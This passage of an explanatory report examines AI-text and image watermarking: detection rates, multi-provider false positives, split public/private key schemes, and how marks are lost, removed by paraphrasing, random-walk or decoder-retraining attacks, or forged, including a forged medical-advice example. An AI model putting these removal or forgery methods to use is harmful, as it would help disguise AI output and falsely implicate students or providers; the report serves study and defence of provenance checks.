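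On prose, the watermark made no more difference than a new seed did. The watermark lowered perplexity by 0.3% on both models, while a new seed left it unchanged on Gemma and raised it by 1.5% on Llama. Another language model then compared unlabeled pairs of marked and unmarked answers, judging each pair in both orders. It rated most pairs as ties, and the marked answers had a win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama. These results were well within the limits the researchers had set beforehand, which were a 5% change in perplexity and a win rate between 45% and 55%.

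The results for code were less clear. The models wrote ten programs for each of 364 problems. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs passed, compared with 63.8% of the unmarked ones. That 3.1-point loss was more than chance would easily explain, and its confidence interval extended just past the five-point limit. The watermark did little harm to code here, but the test can't rule out a slightly larger loss on some models.

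Detection was weak. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages on both models. At 400 tokens it caught 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. On code it did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama, where 0.5 is chance. In this test, that was a bigger problem than the damage many users had complained the watermark would do to their code. Many of the programs had almost nothing to detect, since between 25% and 31% were identical with and without the watermark, and on Gemma fewer than 1% were at least 200 tokens long.

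None of these figures is a detection rate for Claude or Gemini. Claude uses its own version of the method on different models, with settings and a detector that outsiders haven't seen. Nemecek and colleagues tested only English prompts and used the simplest scoring rule, a plain average, although Google also distributes a trained detector. Meta's test of SynthID-Text used a model of similar size and a stricter false positive rate, yet caught 89% of answers of the same length, compared with 39% in the Nemecek test. Neither number is therefore a good guide to how well detection works in a company's product.

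Since October 2026, outsiders have been somewhat better able to test how a watermark affects quality, at least for OpenAI. Rijo reports that OpenAI's text watermark is off by default for API customers, who can switch it on for selected models. A customer could collect the deployed system's answers with and without the watermark and have people grade them. Measuring how well the watermark can be detected would still require access to OpenAI's detector.

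### One text, many keys

Someone who finds a text of unknown origin doesn't know whose key to try. Suppose 20 providers each mark their text with a key of their own, and a teacher has all 20 tests run on an essay that a student wrote without AI. If each test has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{20} \approx 0.18$$

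or 18%. To hold the total near 1%, each test needs a false positive rate of about 0.05%. That is safe even if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one false flag can never be more than the 20 rates added together.

Under the bell-curve assumption, a test that catches 80% of marked passages at a false-positive rate of 1% would catch only about 45% at 0.05%. Getting back to 80% would take about 70% more text, or 340 tokens instead of 200. The required length then grows slowly as keys are added. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, and many of them may never run a text watermark. But even 190 separate keys would require only about 2.2 times the original length. A long essay can meet that requirement, but a product review or a short email may be too short.

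However, a checker may not be able to tighten the threshold. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. If 20 providers each return a yes or no at a 1% false-positive rate, the teacher can't tell a result that barely crossed the threshold from one that far exceeded it. The teacher needs each test's score or p-value, or tests that the providers have already set to the stricter rate.

A single content detector can cover every provider in one test. Combining several detectors raises the false-positive rate, as combining watermark tests does, but by less. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 specialised detectors together wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts, whereas independent errors would have given about 21%. The detectors' mistakes presumably overlapped, because human writing that resembles one model's often resembles another's. Watermark tests with unrelated keys would not have this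 overlap.

Companies that share a marking method may still keep separate checks. OpenAI, for example, says the SynthID signal in its images shows whether OpenAI encoded the picture. Its public page for checking images, audio files and PDFs looks only for OpenAI's signals, so people who suspect another company's generator have to check elsewhere.

One company's model may also edit or translate text that another company's model wrote. The text might then contain parts of two watermarks, or the second model might have erased the first watermark. Nemecek and colleagues found no agreed way to check such text.

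### Opening the tests to outsiders

The easiest remedy that Nemecek and colleagues propose is for providers to publish answers from the same model with and without the watermark, together with the settings used. Anyone could then judge the quality of the actual product and see how much of its code goes unmarked. Producing the answers takes little more than a switch in the software. But a company could pick flattering examples, so someone outside the company should choose the prompts.

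Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the settings wouldn't make marks easier to remove, because the methods that succeed don't use them. That seems right for removal but less certain for forging. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, tested attackers who learn a watermark from a large collection of marked text, without any detector. The attackers' success depended heavily on how many preceding tokens went into each seed, which is one of the settings a provider might publish. Publishing the matched outputs would probably add less risk, since any customer can already collect marked text.

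An accredited auditor could inspect the key records to find out whether customers have separate keys, which can't be determined from published outputs. The auditor could also hear complaints from people who say the detector wrongly flagged them. No such auditor exists yet, and there is no agreed audit procedure. Existing benchmarks use different passage lengths, edits and false positive rates, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one text in 10,000, an auditor would need to test it on about 30,000 unmarked texts without a single flag.

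Few people get access to the detector during an audit, so attackers gain little unless the auditor leaves with a working key and loses it. The audit's findings could become outdated, though, because the company might change how it assigns keys the following month.

A public test would let anyone check for a watermark without asking the provider. Cryptographers have designed text watermarks that work like the digital signatures in signed metadata: anyone can check them with a public key, but the key cannot be used to forge them. According to Milis and colleagues, no such scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. In some, the watermark survives only if an unbroken stretch of the text is left intact, so scattered edits can destroy it. In others, the computation becomes unmanageable when the model has little choice of words.

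Milis and colleagues, from Meta and the University of Maryland, suggest a compromise that works with ordinary watermarks. The provider marks each token with one of two keys at random, as TextSeal does, and publishes only one of them, which gives the public a weaker test. The provider keeps a stronger test that uses both keys. It can also compare the two scores:

$$T = S_{\text{pub}} - S_{\text{priv}}$$

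In untampered text, $T$ is zero on average, whether or not the text is marked. An attacker who uses the public test as a guide will mostly move the public score, so a large positive $T$ suggests forging and a large negative $T$ suggests removal. To decide what counts as large, the software recomputes $T$ 50,000 times, each time swapping the two keys' scores at randomly chosen tokens. If fewer than one in a thousand of these shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, the software reports tampering.

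They tried this on 1,000 answers from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 human-written texts. The attacker's gain depended mainly on how much the public test revealed. When the test gave a score for every token and the watermark was an ordinary one with no private half, the attacker could forge the mark on up to 79% of the human texts. A p-value for the whole text was nearly as useful to the attacker. When the test returned only yes or no, forging succeeded at most about 1% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. A yes-or-no test helped a little with removal by showing the attacker when to stop editing, but plain paraphrasing removed most marks without any detector.

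The split key limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. When the public test revealed scores, attackers who knew that scores were compared and kept the gap small still got up to 45% of their forgeries past both of the provider's tests. Running two tests in a row also gives unmarked text two chances of being falsely flagged, which roughly doubles the rate, from 0.1% to 0.2% in the team's setup. A reader who has only the public test will accept a successful forgery as genuine until the provider says otherwise, so the split protects the provider from false blame better than it protects the public from being fooled. Most of the team work at Meta, which also developed TextSeal, so an outside attempt to break the scheme would be useful.

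These results suggest that a public test should answer only yes or no and limit how often each person can use it. But a checker that has to consider 20 providers needs scores. A shared service could meet both needs by collecting the scores privately, applying the 0.05% threshold to each, and giving the public a single yes or no.

Puccetti outlines a service much like this, which a trusted authority would run and providers would join voluntarily. It would look for signed metadata first and pass the text to each member's detector if it found none. A teacher or a newspaper would make one request instead of 20, and the keys could stay with their owners. Nemecek and colleagues also want a common interface, though theirs would return scores at stated error rates.

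The main difficulty is getting rival companies to agree. Puccetti concludes that no method of identifying AI text can work across providers unless the providers agree with one another and with the authorities. The service would also reduce privacy, because every member would receive every text that anyone submits. It could avoid that by running all the detectors itself, but then it would have to hold every member's keys, and a single break-in could let an attacker forge all the marks.

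Puccetti also describes a looser arrangement, in which several trusted third parties run such services with fewer common standards. It would be easier to set up, and no single operator would control the results. But an attacker who reached the query limit at one service could continue at the next, unless the services counted queries jointly.

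## How marks and detection signals are lost or forged

Most watermarks and signed records that disappear are lost unintentionally, when people shorten, translate or lightly reword text, or when social networks compress pictures. A smaller group of people deliberately removes marks or adds a provider's mark to something the provider never made. A mark that usually survives everyday use may still fail against them.

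### What editing does to a text watermark

OpenAI tested its textGrain detector on edited and unedited 400-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. According to Fan, the detector caught 92% of the unedited passages, 66% of those with 10% of their words replaced by synonyms, and 17% of those with 25% replaced.

Replacing a word also removes evidence from unchanged words after it, because the numbers that textGrain assigns to each token depend on the tokens before it. Suppose the model wrote "cold and grey" and an editor changes "cold" to "chilly". The key had no influence on the choice of "chilly", so that word's score is random. The detector then uses "chilly" to rebuild the numbers for "and" and "grey" and gets different numbers from the ones the model used, so those two words also score at random. If each replacement removed only the replaced word's evidence, detection would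 drop much less. Assuming again that scores follow bell curves, the detector would still catch about 85% of passages after the lighter edit and 68% after the heavier one.

OpenAI's figures imply that about 73% of the signal remained after the lighter edit and 37% after the heavier one. That is roughly what would remain if each replaced word spoiled its own score and the scores of the next two tokens.

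Longer passages can make up for this, but they have to be much longer. When the surviving share of the signal halves, the detector needs four times as much text. To catch 92% of passages again after the 25% edit, it would need about 3,000 tokens. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove a similar relation for very long texts. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens still carries the mark, and $\Delta$ is again the chance that the model writes something other than its most likely token, a text of $n$ tokens is detectable when

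$$n\,\varepsilon^2\Delta^2 \ \text{(textGrain)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad n\,\varepsilon^2\Delta \ \text{(Gumbel-max)}$$

is large. The formula for textGrain assumes a fixed number of columns. Editing enters both formulas in the same way, so textGrain's extra weakness comes from predictable text and not from the edits themselves. They also show that the published detector, which simply adds up the token scores, makes less than full use of the evidence in an edited text. They propose another test that uses the same scores and whose miss rate falls faster as texts get longer. A provider could adopt it without changing the watermark.

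Trimming a text harms detection less than rewording it because the remaining words keep their context. Judging by OpenAI's detection rates for unedited passages of 200 and 400 tokens, cutting a 400-token passage in half does less harm than replacing one word in ten. Translation does the most harm because hardly any of the original tokens remain. Rijo reports that translating or rewording a text mostly removes textGrain's pattern.

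### Pictures under ordinary handling and under attack

Image watermarks survive everyday handling much better, as the tests of SynthID-O and Pixel Seal showed, though severe cropping defeated TrustMark.

Those tests used changes that ordinary users and platforms make. An attacker can instead have another image generator redraw the picture. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this attack on two older marks. A generator redrew small patches one after another, and a scoring model rejected any change that made the picture worse. Before the attack, only about 1 in 170,000 unmarked pictures would have matched the Stable Signature mark as well as the average marked picture did. After the attack, about 1 in 17 would have. For Stable Diffusion's default mark, the rate rose from about 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 5. GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred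 the original pictures.

The researchers called these results preliminary because the generator they used to redraw the pictures was not much weaker than the ones that had made them. The results also provide little evidence about newer marks such as SynthID-O or Pixel Seal, whose published tests mostly cover ordinary edits. They are consistent with what Cao and colleagues concluded about many image watermarks in their 2025 review.

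### When another model rewrites the text

Milis and colleagues found that a full paraphrase by an unmarked model removes most text watermarks. Paraphrasing by hand removes them less reliably. Zhang and colleagues note that paraphrases often leave some strings of words intact, and in a long document these may be enough for detection.

One possible defence is to tie the mark to the text's meaning as well as its exact words. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) adds such a signal to SynthID-Text. Across four kinds of attack, this raised the average F1 score, which combines missed marks and false alarms, by 11.1%, with an especially large gain against paraphrasing. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, mentions meaning-based marks as future work but warns that they face considerable technical difficulties.

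Paraphrasing worked well against the content detectors of 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues. But a language model's paraphrase is still AI-written, so a detector that recognises the paraphrasing model's style can catch it even though the original model's watermark is gone.

How often this works depends on the second model. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test on rewritten abstracts, Pangram caught most of GPT-5's rewrites but few of Muse-Glimmer's. People wrote the original abstracts, so this was not a direct test of disguised AI text. But whether a person or an AI wrote the original, the wording the detector analyzes comes mainly from the model that rewrote it. Someone who paraphrases to escape a watermark may therefore still be caught if the detector recognizes that model's writing.

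### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues asked whether better engineering could ever produce a watermark that nobody can remove. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive certain specified changes, such as a limited number of replaced words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

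1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the request as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. By accumulating such changes, the attacker must also be able to get from any good answer to any other.

The attacker does not need the key and does not even need to know which watermarking method the provider uses.

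The proof treats all the good answers to a request as points on a map, with a path between two answers if one small change turns one into the other. The attacker starts at the marked answer and makes random small changes, keeping each one only if the result is still good. After enough steps, the attacker's position no longer depends on the starting point, just as the order of a thoroughly shuffled deck no longer depends on its original order.

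The final answer is therefore unrelated to the key, which influenced only the starting point. A detector flags such text only at its false positive rate. A useful watermark must have a low false positive rate, which guarantees that nearly all good answers are unmarked, so a long enough walk will almost certainly end at one of them.

If $f$ is the false positive rate, the basic version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about

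$$\frac{1-f}{2}$$

or 49.5% when $f$ is 1%. The division by two is there because this version guarantees that the walk works only from answers of at least median quality. If it works from almost any answer, the success rate approaches $1-f$, or 99%. The number of attempted changes grows in proportion to $t/a$, where $t$ is the number of steps needed to forget the starting point and $a$ is the chance that a change preserves quality.

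Some requests have only one good answer, such as a set of equations with a single solution in a prescribed format. Any change would make that answer worse, which prevents an attacker from removing a watermark but also prevents the provider from adding one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on 200-token news passages generated by the open-weight model Llama 2. For the green-list watermark, the average $z$ fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low for reliable detection, while GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better on average. The model making the changes was far too weak to write comparable articles by itself. When its own articles were compared with the watermarked ones, GPT-4 judged the watermarked article much better every time.

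### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't give a value for $t$, so the attack could in principle take too long to be practical. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on three text watermarks and found that neither held up well.

To test whether repeated changes erase the traces of a text's starting point, researchers produced two different answers to the same request and altered one of them repeatedly, in some cases up to 1,000 times. They then asked language models which answer the result came from. In all 4,555 tests, one of the models identified the right answer. To test whether attackers can judge quality, the researchers compared automatic judges' verdicts on 795 altered texts with human verdicts. The best judge had an F1 score of 77%, so a long attack guided by it would accept many bad changes.

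The attacks removed the mark 26% of the time on average. That figure fell to about 10% when human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

This is good evidence that the random walk was a poor practical attack in 2025, but it does not make the watermarks safe. A text can lose its mark while still closely resembling the original, as happens in ordinary translation. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that more efficient attacks exist. Researchers at ETH Zürich reported removing text watermarks in about 85% of attempts, according to MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024). The automatic judges were also models from 2024 and early 2025, and models have become far more capable since. Zhang and colleagues expected better models to help attackers more than defenders, because checking an answer is usually easier than writing one.

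*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) gives a separate limit on watermarks that requires neither of the theorem's assumptions. It treats marked content as a string of symbols and lets the attacker alter each one independently. No watermark can survive once the share of altered symbols passes a certain threshold. For example, if a mark is made of ones and zeros and an attacker flips each bit with a probability of one half, only noise remains, whatever the design.

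The theorem also concerns answers of equal quality, which may differ in content. A student may be happy with any essay that would get the same grade. But someone who wants to pass off a particular picture or quote a particular statement has to keep its content, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mark can be removed without changing it.

The effort needed to remove a watermark therefore matters more in practice than whether removal is possible. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) measures robustness by limiting each attacker to a fixed number of model calls or attempted changes and requiring the attack to preserve the content. It considers only attackers whose own models are weaker than the provider's, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model could use that instead.

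Many users never attack a watermark. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful when people make little effort to hide that they used AI. They also accept that weak watermarks can help keep AI text out of training data, since people may have had no reason to remove the mark from that text.

### Forged marks

A forged mark can do more harm than a missing one, because people treat a positive result as evidence. Someone could write instructions for a crime, add an AI provider's watermark and publish them as the output of that provider's model. *MetaSeal* (2025), which proposes a defence for images, also considers forgers who harm creators by linking their names to bad work, or who sell fakes that carry a valid mark.

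Someone could also put an AI company's mark on an essay that a student wrote, and a teacher who trusts the detector would conclude that the student cheated. A forger could discredit a genuine news photograph in the same way. A provider that keeps logs could check whether it generated the content, but the student has no comparable proof.

Forgers of text marks typically collect many marked answers and learn which words the key makes more likely in which contexts. The ETH Zürich researchers succeeded in about 80% of their attempts in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH's SRI Lab, reports that SynthID-Text was harder to forge with the same attack. The researchers did not adapt the attack to SynthID-Text, though, so a forger who did might do better. Cao and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to copy a valid mark from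 a legitimate image onto a manipulated one.

### Why surviving edits makes forging easier

A robust watermark remains readable after somebody edits the text, so the detector also accepts text the provider didn't write. For example, a chatbot's long answer might include the sentence "This medicine is not safe during pregnancy". Deleting "not" reverses the advice but leaves the watermark almost untouched. A detector that tolerates more editing lets a forger change more of the text while keeping the provider's mark.

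Signed metadata is at the other extreme: nobody can alter a picture and keep a valid record, but ordinary compression invalidates the record too.

Designers of text watermarks face a similar trade-off when choosing how many preceding tokens go into each seed. If a seed uses only one, replacing a word spoils only that word's score and the next one's. But the key then produces only one pattern for each word in the vocabulary, and a forger will repeatedly see the patterns for common words. The table assumes that edits fall at random and that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

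| Preceding tokens in each seed | Signal left after replacing 10% of tokens | Signal left after replacing 25% | Possible contexts a forger faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 56% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 73% | 42% | 10 billion |
| 4 | 59% | 24% | 100 billion billion |

Real writing uses only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts, so forgery is easier than the last column suggests. SynthID-Text's use of four preceding tokens may still be one reason the Zürich attack worked poorly against it.

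Cryptographers try to avoid the conflict by deciding in advance how much change is acceptable. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines a forgery as a text that passes the check but differs greatly from everything the provider generated. Its scheme hides a signature for one block of text in the next block, and the signature stays valid after small changes to the block it covers. This makes it possible to prove that nobody can forge a wholly new text. The scheme can't prevent someone from deleting "not", because any rule that allows one-word corrections also allows malicious changes of the same size.

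### Careless, mildly motivated and determined users

Watermarks work best when a careless user copies a chatbot's answer or posts a generated picture unchanged. Li told Fan that textGrain's main practical use is against people who paste AI text without changing it. textGrain can still miss short passages, mathematics and code. Image marks usually survive posting, but signed metadata survives only if the platform keeps it. Good content detectors also do well on this kind of text because nobody has tried to disguise it.

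Someone mildly motivated may spend a few minutes swapping words, using a paraphrasing service or trying something like the removal tool that appeared after Anthropic's announcement. Any of these may defeat a text watermark, judging by what a 25% change in wording did to textGrain. A content detector is then often the better choice, provided it recognises the model that did the paraphrasing. For pictures, the watermark is often the better choice. A screenshot removes signed metadata, but a good watermark will probably survive it, and content detectors have had trouble with files from the internet.

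None of the methods is reliable against someone who is determined to hide their use of AI and has time and some technical skill. Such a person can also switch to a model that leaves no mark. Srinivasan concludes that the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI content from popular models remains identifiable. He expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. For disinformation, Zhang and colleagues suggest that verifying where content came from is often more important than establishing whether AI made it.

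## Models that leave no mark

A watermark test can only find content from a system whose operator applied the watermark. Content may lack a watermark for four reasons. The provider may not have added one. Someone may have run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, without the watermarking step. Someone may have altered a model so that it no longer produces the watermark its developer built in. Or the writer may have used a model or service designed to make AI text pass as human writing.

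### Providers and customers who don't want a mark

The extra computation is a weak reason for a provider to leave text unmarked. Sander and colleagues found that their TextSeal watermark slowed five Qwen models by at most 0.3%, compared with 0.4% to 1.1% for SynthID-Text. Speculative decoding can increase the overhead, but a provider is more likely to worry about its customers. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists competitive risk among the main reasons few companies had deployed text watermarks.

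After Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions because of it. Business Insider interviewed four who had cancelled, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Some disliked having a lasting mark in their work, or worried that it would reveal their use of AI in projects for clients. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, feared that the mark would remain in original writing that Claude had only translated or spell-checked. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* that a tool for removing the mark had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 19 August.

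Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations, so it may have lost very little from the protest. Villarroya switched partly to Grok, but Grok's text might be watermarked too. SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking* says the company marks text from the Grok models it offers to developers, although a customer's administrators can opt out. OpenAI's text watermark is off by default for its API customers. Text from a provider that has a watermark may therefore be unmarked because the customer chose not to use the watermark.

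Others object on principle. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that a writing tool must not sacrifice any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where a text came from. Google found that Gemini users rated marked answers about as highly as unmarked ones, but that doesn't address the objection of someone who thinks only a sentence's meaning and sound should influence its words.

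### Running the model yourself

Someone who downloads a model can use any software to sample its tokens. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that this makes it easy to disable any watermark applied at that step. Usually there is no watermark to disable, because ordinary software for running models doesn't contain the developer's secret key. Releasing the key with the model would make the watermark easier to forge.

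Most people who run their own models probably aren't trying to avoid a watermark. A law firm may want to keep confidential documents on its own computers, and a small company may want to save on fees or adapt a model to its products. To show how often people share and use edited models, Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face by early 2025, with over 200 million downloads. These figures don't show how many users want to deceive anyone, but those who do get the same unmarked text as everyone else.

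How much a user gives up by switching to an open-weight model depends on how good those models are. In early 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues thought the latest ones had nearly overtaken the best closed models. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. In Desai and colleagues' test of recognising AI writing, for example, the best open-weight model trailed Claude Fable 5.2.

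A programmer who leaves a model to work alone for a day would notice that gap, but someone who wants fake product reviews or a passable school essay hardly would, since much older models could already write those. So the people with the most reason to avoid a watermark can often switch models and lose little.

### Putting the mark in the weights

A developer can try to make the mark independent of the user's software by changing the model itself, so that its own probabilities already favour the marked words. One method trains a copy of the model, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher, while the teacher runs with a green-list watermark. For each token in the training text, the software compares the two models' probabilities and adjusts the student to reduce

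$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f_k(p_t^{\text{teacher}})\,\Vert\,p_t^{\text{student}}\right)$$

Here $f_k$ adds the green-list bonus using the key $k$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the result, reaching zero only if the two match exactly. If the training works, the student produces marked text when run with any ordinary software, and the developer tests for the mark by counting green words as usual.

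The student model has to learn a pattern that looks random, and it has far more green lists to learn if each one depends on the two preceding tokens instead of one. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenMarkX* that a two-token mark reached an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

If a student model can easily learn a watermark's pattern, so can a forger. Gloaguen and colleagues think this matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who wants harmful text with a genuine watermark can have the model write it.

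Xue and colleagues' own method, OpenMark, trains the pattern together with the model, which shifts the pattern towards one the model can learn. A small network selects which next words to favour based on the previous ten. The developer keeps this network private and uses it for detection. The detector caught 92% of 200-token passages from Llama-3-8B at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers also marked three models separately. Each model's detector flagged 91% to 92% of that model's own passages and at most 1.3% of passages from either of the other two, so this kind of mark can show which model wrote a text.

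Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the model's last layer. That layer takes a list of numbers $h$, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a table of weights $U$ to get a score for every token. OpenStamp adds a second table, $\Delta W$:

$$\text{scores} = (U + \Delta W)\,h$$

The second table roughly sorts contexts into groups by meaning and gives each group its own green list. A paraphrase usually stays in the same group as the original, which helps the mark survive. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 91% of paraphrased passages from Llama-2-7B and 79% from Mistral-7B.

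The developer releases only the sum of the two tables, so a user can't simply leave out the second. Throwing away the whole layer doesn't work well either. When Bakshi and colleagues reset the layer and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was 352, versus 15 for the marked model.

But anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the marked ones and recover $\Delta W$, so OpenStamp can't protect a model that its developer has already released without a mark. Its detector also has to run the text through both the marked and unmarked models. The scores of unmarked text vary with the source, so no single threshold guarantees the same false positive rate for every kind of writing.

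### What further training does to the mark

People who download a model often train it further, perhaps on medical questions or a company's own documents. This can unintentionally erase a built-in mark. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark's ability to survive such changes its durability. The table shows the results of three sets of tests.

| Mark | Tested by | Further training | False positive rate | Marked text caught before | Caught after |
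|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, learned by imitation | Gloaguen and colleagues | 500 steps on web text | 5% | 99% | 35% |
| Green list, learned by imitation | Gloaguen and colleagues | 2,500 steps on web text | 5% | 99% | 22% |
| Green list, learned by imitation | Xue and colleagues | 300 steps on maths | 5% | 96% | 48% |
| Green list, learned by imitation | Xue and colleagues | 1,500 steps on maths | 5% | 96% | 23% |
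| OpenMark | Xue and colleagues | 300 steps on maths | 5% | 99% | 70% |
| OpenMark | Xue and colleagues | 1,500 steps on maths | 5% | 99% | 37% |
| OpenStamp, tested on news text | Bakshi and colleagues | Following instructions | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenStamp, tested on answers to instructions | Bakshi and colleagues | Following instructions | 1% | Not given | 70% |

A test that catches 22% of marked passages and wrongly flags 5% of unmarked ones is nearly useless for judging a single passage. OpenMark lasts longer than the older method, but at a stricter false positive rate of 1%, its detection rates after further training drop to 43% and 17%. Gloaguen and colleagues used only 100 passages for each figure, so their 35% could be off by about nine points either way, which isn't enough to change the conclusion.

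The mark fades because ordinary text contains many red words, and a model trained on it learns to use them again. Xue and colleagues tested this explanation by training marked models on different kinds of text. Ordinary text made the mark much harder to detect, while marked text preserved it. Text with the reverse pattern, in which red words were unusually common, also sharply reduced detection. OpenMark slows the loss with a training step that makes the model resist shifting toward that reverse pattern.

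How much a mark fades also depends on the subject. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, detection on general text was 55% after 2,500 steps of training on maths, but 22% after as many steps on web text. Training on maths reduced detection on maths text further. OpenStamp shows a similar split, and its weak spot is instruction-following, which matters because people mostly use chatbots by giving them instructions.

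Users often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely or deleting the least important ones. This mostly preserves the mark, because these methods try to keep the model's output the same. Blending a marked model with its unmarked original does more damage. With an equal blend, the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate was 50% for the green-list mark in Gloaguen and colleagues' test and 57% for OpenMark in Xue and colleagues'. This is a harsh test, since someone who has the unmarked original could just use it.

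Longer imitation training may help the mark survive later training. Gloaguen and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small older model, on about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on maths, the detector caught 91% of passages from a version that had learned the mark from the start and 48% from the standard version, at a false positive rate of 1%. After the same number of steps on web text, it caught 57% and 47%. Doing this for a large modern model would be expensive, and nobody can tell from the GPT-2 results how well it would work.

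So far, the evidence that people strip watermarks out of a model's weights comes mainly from researchers. This is weak reassurance, because users have no reason to strip a mark if the developer never built one in, and anyone who does strip one has no reason to announce it.

### Image decoders trained to mark

Building a watermark into an image generator takes little data or computing time. Meta's Stable Signature does it by retraining the decoder that produces the final pixels, which requires fewer than 500 images and one minute on a single graphics processor, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025).

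Training a generator's decoder to add the watermark itself also reduces reliability only slightly. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes a decoder trained to imitate a separate watermarking network. After various edits to the pictures, the watermark reader recovered 94.4% of the message bits from the trained decoder's pictures and 95.2% from those marked by the separate network. That network worked on the generator's compressed version of the picture. A decoder trained to imitate a network that worked on the pixels failed to reproduce that network's finer patterns.

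These figures concern edits to pictures, but a user with the weights can edit the decoder instead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed the Stable Signature mark by training the decoder further, without making the pictures look worse. *Towards Effective User Attribution for Latent Diffusion Models via Watermark-Informed Blending* (2024) reports that attempts to remove a different decoder mark tended to leave visible flaws. Both results may well be right, since the marks and the attacks differed. A user who can still download the original, unmarked decoder can use that and doesn't need to remove either mark.

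A developer might give each customer a decoder with a different signature to trace leaked pictures. The same 2024 study found that customers can defeat this by combining their decoders. The combined decoder keeps the bits that two signatures share and produces random bits where they differ. Two random 48-bit signatures agree on 24 bits on average, and about half of the other 24 would match by chance, so the combined decoder's pictures would match either customer's signature on about 36 bits. That is fewer than the 41 matches needed in the earlier Stable Signature example, so neither customer would be identified.

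### When a model learns from marked text

A model can also acquire a watermark by accident. Companies often train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. If those answers are watermarked, the smaller model becomes slightly more likely to use the words that the watermark's key favours.

Sander and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher that wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems. They kept only correct, well-formed solutions to problems that the student, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, couldn't already solve. After training on TextSeal-marked solutions, the student's score on a test of school maths rose from 64.5% to 79.9%. A student trained on unmarked solutions reached 75.5%, so the watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying a model's abilities.

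To look for the mark, the researchers fed the student each training solution one token at a time and recorded the next token to which it gave the highest probability. They scored those predictions with the key. They counted each short run of preceding tokens only once per solution, because when a run recurred, the student might just be copying a word from earlier in the text. The p-value for TextSeal was about $2 \times 10^{-84}$ with a plain count, and smaller still when the test weighted uncertain tokens more heavily. SynthID-Text and the Gumbel-max watermark also left clear traces.

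The tiny p-value comes from roughly two million predictions, so it doesn't show that the student's own writing is easy to recognise. By a rough calculation, if the signal were spread evenly, a 200-token passage would contain about 0.2 standard deviations of it, while a test with a 1% false positive rate needs about 2.3. The signal would probably be even weaker in new text, because the researchers measured it on the solutions that the student had trained on.

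This kind of test can therefore help a provider show that a rival trained on its output, but a teacher can't use it to check whether AI wrote an essay. The provider needs the watermark key, the training text and the suspected model's predictions. For the training text, it might use its own logs of what a suspected customer received, but if the model is closed, it would need the rival's cooperation or a court order to get the predictions. A positive result doesn't prove deliberate copying, because the model might have trained on web pages where other people had posted watermarked text.

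### Text made to pass as human

Content detectors can check the output of models that leave no mark, and the best ones do well on text that nobody has tried to disguise. But a developer can use a detector's scores to adjust a tool until its text scores as human.

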